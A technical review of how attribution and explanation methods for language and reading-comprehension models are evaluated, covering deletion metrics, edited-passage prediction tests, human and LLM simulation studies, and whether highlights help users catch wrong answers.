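The researchers tested leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE on film-review sentences. Marg averages over the words that BERT predicts are likely in a word's place, and HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing everything else with padding tokens. They then varied how the evaluation altered the sentences. Higher scores are better in every column.

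| Method | Deletes top words | Replaces top words with BERT's suggestions | Pads low-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best when the evaluation alters the text in much the same way as the method's own calculation does. A researcher could therefore determine which method ranks first by choosing what replaces the deleted words. Ju and colleagues recommend that the field stop using such measures to rank attribution methods. LIME's good results on ERASER warrant the same caution, because LIME also calculates its scores by removing words.

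Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, accept that some measures favor certain methods but draw a different conclusion. They point out that leave-one-out is optimal by definition on two deletion measures, one of which checks whether removing the top word changes the prediction. They suggest that researchers who believe a measure captures the quality of an explanation search directly for the explanation that scores best on it.

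Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the most promising partial rankings. They expected critics to object that the search would merely exploit the measure, so they also planted cues that determined the label in the training data. The cue was a single word, a whole sentence or a systematic choice between common words, such as "a" and "the". The last three columns show the share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top.

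| Method | Comprehensiveness | One word | Whole sentence | Common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

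The search did about as well as the best existing methods on the planted cues, so it hadn't simply found meaningless sets of words. But the table also shows that comprehensiveness can rank methods incorrectly. Integrated gradients scored much higher than the plain gradient on this measure, yet the plain gradient found more of the planted words in all three tests. (The planted cues required newly trained models, so the comparison isn't exact.)

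A method can do well on these measures by searching directly for sets of words that score highly. Hase and colleagues found that trying random sets of words and keeping the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with the same limit on the number of model runs. Searching this way makes sense for finding a few words that are enough to produce the answer, but the result is much weaker evidence of which words the model used when it had the whole passage.

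Searching also takes a lot of computation for reading comprehension. Zhou and Shah's sentences averaged 19 words, and their simplest search takes about 380 model runs for a sentence of that length. The number of runs grows with the square of the length, so a passage of 150 words would take more than 22,000. Scoring sentences instead of words would reduce the number considerably.

Zhou and Shah ultimately want researchers to test whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious cue. Such a test avoids the circularity, although a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. Another option is to check whether similar inputs get similar attributions. Ju and colleagues object that a model may process two similar sentences differently even when it gives the same answer, and faithful attributions should then differ too.

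### Deletion scores for context attribution

Methods for language models face the same problem. Trinh and colleagues found that the drop in the response's log-probability and the correlation with random removals mostly agreed about which methods were best, but there are clear exceptions. These are the results for Qwen 3 8B on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages:

| Method | Drop, top part removed | Drop, top five removed | Correlation with random removals |
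|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.66 | 120.02 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 99.75 | 146.37 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 50.23 | 147.34 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 49.81 | 140.27 | 0.56 |

ContextCite ranks best by correlation and worst by the drop after five removals, while AttriBoT does best when only one part is removed. These results are consistent with the researchers' warning that each measure favors methods that calculate scores in a similar way.

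A few long responses can also dominate the average drop in log-probability, because a response's log-probability is summed over all its tokens and has no lower limit. Comprehensiveness doesn't have this weakness, because it can't exceed the model's original confidence.

Trinh and colleagues propose measuring accuracy instead. They use the two shares described earlier, which are how much of the context's benefit the top segments provide alone and how much disappears without them. These correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that higher is better for both.

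Accuracy is easier to interpret than log-probability, and rewording the response doesn't affect it. But accuracy measures support for the correct answer, which may differ from the answer the model gave. If an outdated document leads a model to the wrong date, removing that document raises accuracy, so an attribution that correctly identifies the document as the source of the response gets a negative score.

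## Predicting how a model reacts to edited passages

Masked text is unlike a model's training data, so the model's reaction to it can be hard to interpret. Researchers can instead edit the passage so that it still reads naturally, for example by changing a person's nationality or adding a sentence about someone else. If an attribution for the original passage shows what the model relied on, it should help predict which edits will change the answer. In 2021, Ye and colleagues used this idea to compare attribution methods.

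### The two documentaries

One of their examples is a HotpotQA question about whether two films are both documentaries. Their model, a version of RoBERTa, correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients and DiffMask both give high scores to the word "documentary" in the two film descriptions, so a user would probably conclude that the model had found the two genres and compared them.

The researchers then replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one description, in the other, and in both. A model that checked the genres should have changed its answer each time, but RoBERTa answered "yes" to all three edited versions. The researchers' own pairwise method had given little weight to links involving "documentary" and more to links with the question. This explanation looked less plausible but matched the model's behavior better.

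The word scores weren't necessarily wrong, however. Integrated gradients compares "documentary" with an empty or masked word, while the edit compares it with another genre. Suppose that the model says "yes" whenever it finds any genre word in each description. Masking "documentary" would then change the answer, so the word would deserve a high score, but "romance" would serve just as well. The example mainly refutes the conclusion that a user would draw from the scores. (The edits aren't perfectly natural either: Ye and colleagues concede that a romance about smoking is an unlikely film.)

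### Scoring the links between words

Their pairwise method builds on *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), which applied integrated gradients to attention instead of word vectors. Each attention head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. A large weight doesn't show that the link between the two positions affected the answer. In one example, a BERT model judged that two sentences contradicted each other. The separator between them had large attention weights but contributed little to the prediction. The links that contributed most were between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

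If $A$ stands for the attention weights and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha$$

In the baseline, all the weights are zero, so no position draws on any other. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, which took about a second for a 128-token input to the smaller BERT. Ye and colleagues add up a link's attributions over all heads and layers to get one score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of words.

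They describe the original method as scaling the weights of all layers together, and they object that layers aren't independent. In an ordinary run, the attention weights in a higher layer depend on the vectors it receives from the layers below. If the software sets every weight by hand, weakening a link in layer 1 can't alter the weights in layer 2, and the gradient misses part of that link's effect. Their version therefore scales one layer $l$ at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual:

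$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/l}(\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha$$

A toy network shows the difference. Information reaches the answer through a link of weight $a$ in layer 1 and then a link of weight $b$ in layer 2. The output is $a \cdot b$, the network always sets $b$ equal to $a$, and both are 1. If we scale both weights by hand, each link gets a score of 0.5, as in the earlier product example. If we scale only $a$, by a factor $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ changes with it and the output is $\alpha^2$. The slope, $2\alpha$, averages 1 along the path, so the first link gets a score of 1. The second link also gets 1, because $a$ stays at 1 while we scale $b$.

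The new scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Within a layer, the scores add up to the change in the output when all of that layer's attention weights go from zero to their real values. Adding the layers together counts the same evidence several times, so we can use the totals to rank pairs but not to divide up the answer's probability.

The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because the original calculation by Hao and colleagues may already have been close to the layer-by-layer version. They explain their method using a single layer and describe the baseline as one where tokens don't attend to each other "in a layer".

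### Three tests with edited questions and passages

Ye and colleagues turn a question like the one about the documentaries into a prediction task:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the two genres".
2. Edit the passage in ways that test the hypothesis, and record whether the answer ever changes.
3. Using only the attribution for the original passage, add up the scores of the relevant words and predict the outcome from whether the total is above a threshold.

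If $P$ is the set of relevant words, the total is $\sum_{i \in P} s_i$ for a method that scores single words. For a pairwise method, it is the sum of $s_{ij}$ over all pairs with at least one word in $P$.

The first test uses 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, such as whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts are both from Germany. The relevant words are the ones that state the property in question, such as "German" and "French" in this example. The researchers swapped these words in the passages to make four versions of each example, including the original. The model changed its answer at least once for 52% of the questions.

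The second test uses 50 two-part HotpotQA questions. The main part of one question asks what government position a woman held, and the rest identifies her. The strongest link in the pairwise attribution was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador", which suggests that the model ignored the identifying part. When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered "United States secretary". They wrote two such sentences for each question, and these changed the answer for 56% of the questions. To predict whether the answer would change, they used the share of the question's total attribution score that falls on its main part.

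The third test uses 276 SQuAD questions with misleading AddSent sentences. The researchers predicted that these sentences would not mislead the model if names and numbers in the question had high scores.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions before the slash and the AUC after it. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random case with one outcome above a random case with the other, where 0.5 is chance. Archipelago, another pairwise method, masks nearly everything except the words it is scoring.

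| Method | Yes/no | Two-part | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | 52 | 56 | 52 |
| Model's confidence | 64 / 0.50 | 66 / 0.66 | 58 / 0.58 |
| LIME | 72 / 0.74 | 74 / 0.71 | 68 / 0.68 |
| SHAP | 72 / 0.71 | 76 / 0.75 | 66 / 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 72 / 0.75 | 72 / 0.78 | 62 / 0.61 |
| DiffMask | 66 / 0.60 | 68 / 0.62 | 58 / 0.54 |
| Archipelago | 56 / 0.53 | 62 / 0.58 | 59 / 0.56 |
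| Attention links, all layers together | 66 / 0.64 | 72 / 0.79 | 69 / 0.73 |
| Attention links, layer by layer | 84 / 0.88 | 78 / 0.82 | 70 / 0.72 |

The layer-by-layer method has the highest accuracy in all three tests, but its lead is tiny in two of them. On the two-part questions, it scores 78% against 76%, a difference of one question. On AddSent, it leads LIME by about six cases out of 276. Its lead is large only on the yes/no questions, where it makes 42 correct predictions out of 50, compared with 36 for the best word-level methods.

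The accuracies are also too high in absolute terms, because the researchers chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the test cases themselves. For example, the model's confidence has an AUC of 0.50 on the yes/no questions, which is no better than chance, yet the best threshold gives it an accuracy of 64%. By a rough calculation, random scores would reach about 58%, which is more than Archipelago achieved.

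The advantage on the yes/no questions also holds for AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In the paper's significance tests, the layer-by-layer method beat every word-level method on the yes/no questions and on AddSent. On the two-part questions, it didn't significantly beat SHAP or integrated gradients.

These results support one pairwise method more than they support scoring pairs in general, although Ye and colleagues take them as support for pairwise attribution. On the yes/no questions, the other two pairwise methods did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The researchers also designed the method that the results favor and wrote the HotpotQA edits themselves, so a larger set of edits by other people would be a stronger test.

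The procedure also requires someone to choose the relevant words before adding up their scores, so it is useful mainly for checking a suspicion that a developer already has about the model.

Later methods score larger groups of words. *SPEX* (2025) can search for interactions among up to 1,000 parts of an input, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs. ProxySPEX assumes that if a large group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too. On HotpotQA, SPEX found interactions that agreed with human annotations, which is evidence of plausibility. ProxySPEX learns from masked inputs, so we can't infer from its accuracy on those inputs how well it would predict the effect of a natural edit.

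### Changes in paragraph order

Ye and colleagues also reordered the paragraphs in passages without changing any words. This often changed the model's answer, but they don't report a rate. They suspect that the model had learned to prefer certain positions, for example because the answer tends to be in the first retrieved paragraph. None of the attribution methods could reveal such a preference.

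The prediction procedure fails here because it adds up the scores of edited words, and no words were edited. Pairwise scores don't help either, because two words can be strongly linked for reasons unrelated to their paragraph's position.

### Larger sets of realistic edits

Writing edits by hand is slow, which is why two of the three tests have only 50 questions. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write both versions of each text. It first specifies how properties such as a job applicant's race and experience depend on each other, then changes one property and updates those that depend on it. The language model writes both texts from the same template and persona to keep other differences small. The effect of the edit is the tested model's output on the new text minus its output on the old one.

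Toker and colleagues' three datasets concern disease detection, job applications and workplace violence, not reading comprehension. The explanations they score are also of whole properties instead of words. One of their measures could still be useful for reading models. It checks whether an explanation correctly predicts which of two edits will have the larger effect, so it needs neither a threshold nor scores on the same scale as the output. The best methods estimated an edit's effect by matching the text to similar ones, using vectors from a model trained on the same data, but Toker and colleagues still found much room for improvement. They also cite an earlier benchmark of human-edited restaurant reviews, on which many popular methods did no better than a simple form of this matching.

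### People as predictors

A good model mostly gives the answers people already expect. This complicates the usual argument that attributions have taught people something if people can predict the model's answers better after seeing them. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what we already believe. For example, people reject a valid argument that no birds can fly more often than the same argument that no cats can fly.

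González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tried to control for this by including a model that people wouldn't expect. They trained one BERT model normally on SQuAD 2.0 and another to ignore the question's meaning and pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs. Both models also answered questions about passages containing AddSent sentences.

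In the first experiment, 123 crowdworkers tried to predict the models' answers to 35 questions each. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights on the ten words that the plain gradient or integrated gradients scored highest. After each prediction, they learned what the model had answered. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer, excluding each person's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as practice.

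| Model and passages | No highlights | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, ordinary passages | 45 | 79 | 84 |
| Normal model, AddSent | 38 | 49 | 52 |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16 | 69 | 58 |
| Last-word model, AddSent | 12 | 72 | 63 |

A study with only the normal model would have favored integrated gradients. With the last-word model, the plain gradient was better by 9 to 11 points. Without highlights, people never figured out the last-word rule, even though they saw the model's prediction after every question. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time.

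Highlights clearly helped, but possibly because participants could copy the model's answer from the highlighted words without learning why the model chose it. González and colleagues limited every map to ten words, which makes the methods comparable but doesn't prevent copying when those words include the answer. People without highlights found the correct answer on ordinary passages a surprisingly low 46% of the time, so the highlights may also have helped partly by reducing how much participants had to read. A better test would show the highlights for one passage and ask for predictions on an edited passage without highlights, as Ye and colleagues did with their formula.

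In the second experiment, 48 crowdworkers saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model that would perform better in practice. When they compared the normal model with the last-word model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with the plain gradient and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with TinyBERT, a smaller model that scores about 20 F1 points lower than the normal one. With the plain gradient, people still chose correctly 85% of the time, but with integrated gradients their accuracy fell to 52%, about the same as guessing.

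In that second comparison, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of the comments on integrated gradients, compared with about 15% for the plain gradient. People were probably choosing the model whose highlights looked more sensible, so this doesn't show that the plain gradient is more faithful. González and colleagues suggest that engineers might make better use of integrated gradients than crowdworkers do.

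### Predicting whether a language model follows an edited passage

A language model can answer from memory as well as from the passage, so editing a fact in the passage makes the two sources conflict. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used such edits to test attribution methods on five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced a value, typically a date, everywhere it occurred in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the new value, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

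Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory by this definition. The researchers then checked whether attributions for the original answers could identify these cases without an edit. Leave-one-out, applied to whole passages, had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models. The best method, with an average AUC of 0.79, compared the model's probabilities at the exact token where the value appears, with and without all the passages. Checking whether a passage supports the answer was no better than chance.

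Leave-one-out's weak result may be partly due to the difference between removing a fact and contradicting it. If the model already knows a date, removing the passage that states it has little effect on the answer, so the passage scores low. The model may still copy a new date if the passage is edited.

Even with an AUC of 0.79, a detector can be wrong about most of the answers it flags when few answers come from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, 8.2% did, or 82 of every 1,000. A detector with this AUC might catch 70% of those while wrongly flagging a quarter of the others, so only 57 of the roughly 287 answers it flagged would have come from memory. Abbas and colleagues also warn that their best signal measures the information stored in the model before it received the passages, not the information it used to answer.

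Whether a model uses an edited passage depends partly on how believable the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the original, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. An early version of the experiment left the original value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

Stronger models may detect the edits. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B answered with the value in the passage but added the one it had memorized and a warning that the passage seemed wrong. Models below 7 billion parameters never did this. Such answers count as following the passage, even though they show that the model also used what it had memorized. Today's leading models are probably even better at detecting false dates.

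### Can one language model predict another?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, replaced the human predictor with GPT-5-mini. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in each pair about the same SQuAD 2.0 passage. GPT-5-mini received a smaller model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer. Because the passage stayed the same, this tests predictions for new questions instead of edited text. The attributions came from a version of SHAP for language models. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

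| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Same sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Word scores did not help predict how a model reacts to edited passages, but sentence scores seem to have helped a great deal. A randomly chosen sentence improved the predictions for Llama by only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered.

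However, the prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini omit the passage, although their formal description of the test includes it. An attributed sentence therefore gave GPT-5-mini part of a text it otherwise didn't have. The sentence may have helped because it contained facts about the topic of both questions, not because it revealed how the smaller model works. The reasoning texts have a similar problem. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of its value wasn't specific to Llama. Giving GPT-5-mini the whole passage in every condition would distinguish between the two explanations.

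GPT-5-mini also seems sensitive to wording. Adding the top word to the sentence cut the gain for Llama by almost half, even though it removed no information. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, the gain from the sentence was only 3.9 points.

Asking a model to explain itself is an alternative to attribution, but the evidence that this helps predict its behavior is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations improved predictions of their behavior by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and unusual behavior on open-ended prompts and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. After training to explain themselves better, the models gave confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. These predictions helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

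Models can also mispredict how missing input would change their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten models that read both text and images. They gave each model only part of the input and asked what it would answer with the rest, then supplied the missing part. In 78 of 80 combinations of model and task setting, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted. On film genres, the typical model changed 70% of its answers after predicting that it would change fewer than 10%.

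### Do highlights help people find wrong answers?

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge whether language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and each student had up to two minutes per question. Some students saw highlights that linked facts in the question to the steps of the answer. The models generated these highlights themselves, so they aren't attribution scores, but they look much the same to a user.

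| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Accepted a correct answer | 84% | 79% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 45% | 28% |

With the highlights, people worked faster and accepted more correct answers but also many more wrong ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. Based on these figures, highlights would raise a user's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. That is realistic for many tasks, and Nguyen and colleagues expect an overall benefit in practice. But users would still miss more wrong answers, and catching those is the main reason people check.

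It might help to warn people when an attribution is weak instead of showing them which words scored high. *OmniTrace* (2026) found some support for this in a model that answers questions about audio. The model's answers were more likely to be wrong when little of its attention fell on the recording (AUC 0.74). The same signal failed on images and video, and on a second model.

Readers may benefit more from seeing flaws in an explanation than from a clean set of highlights. In a user study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.
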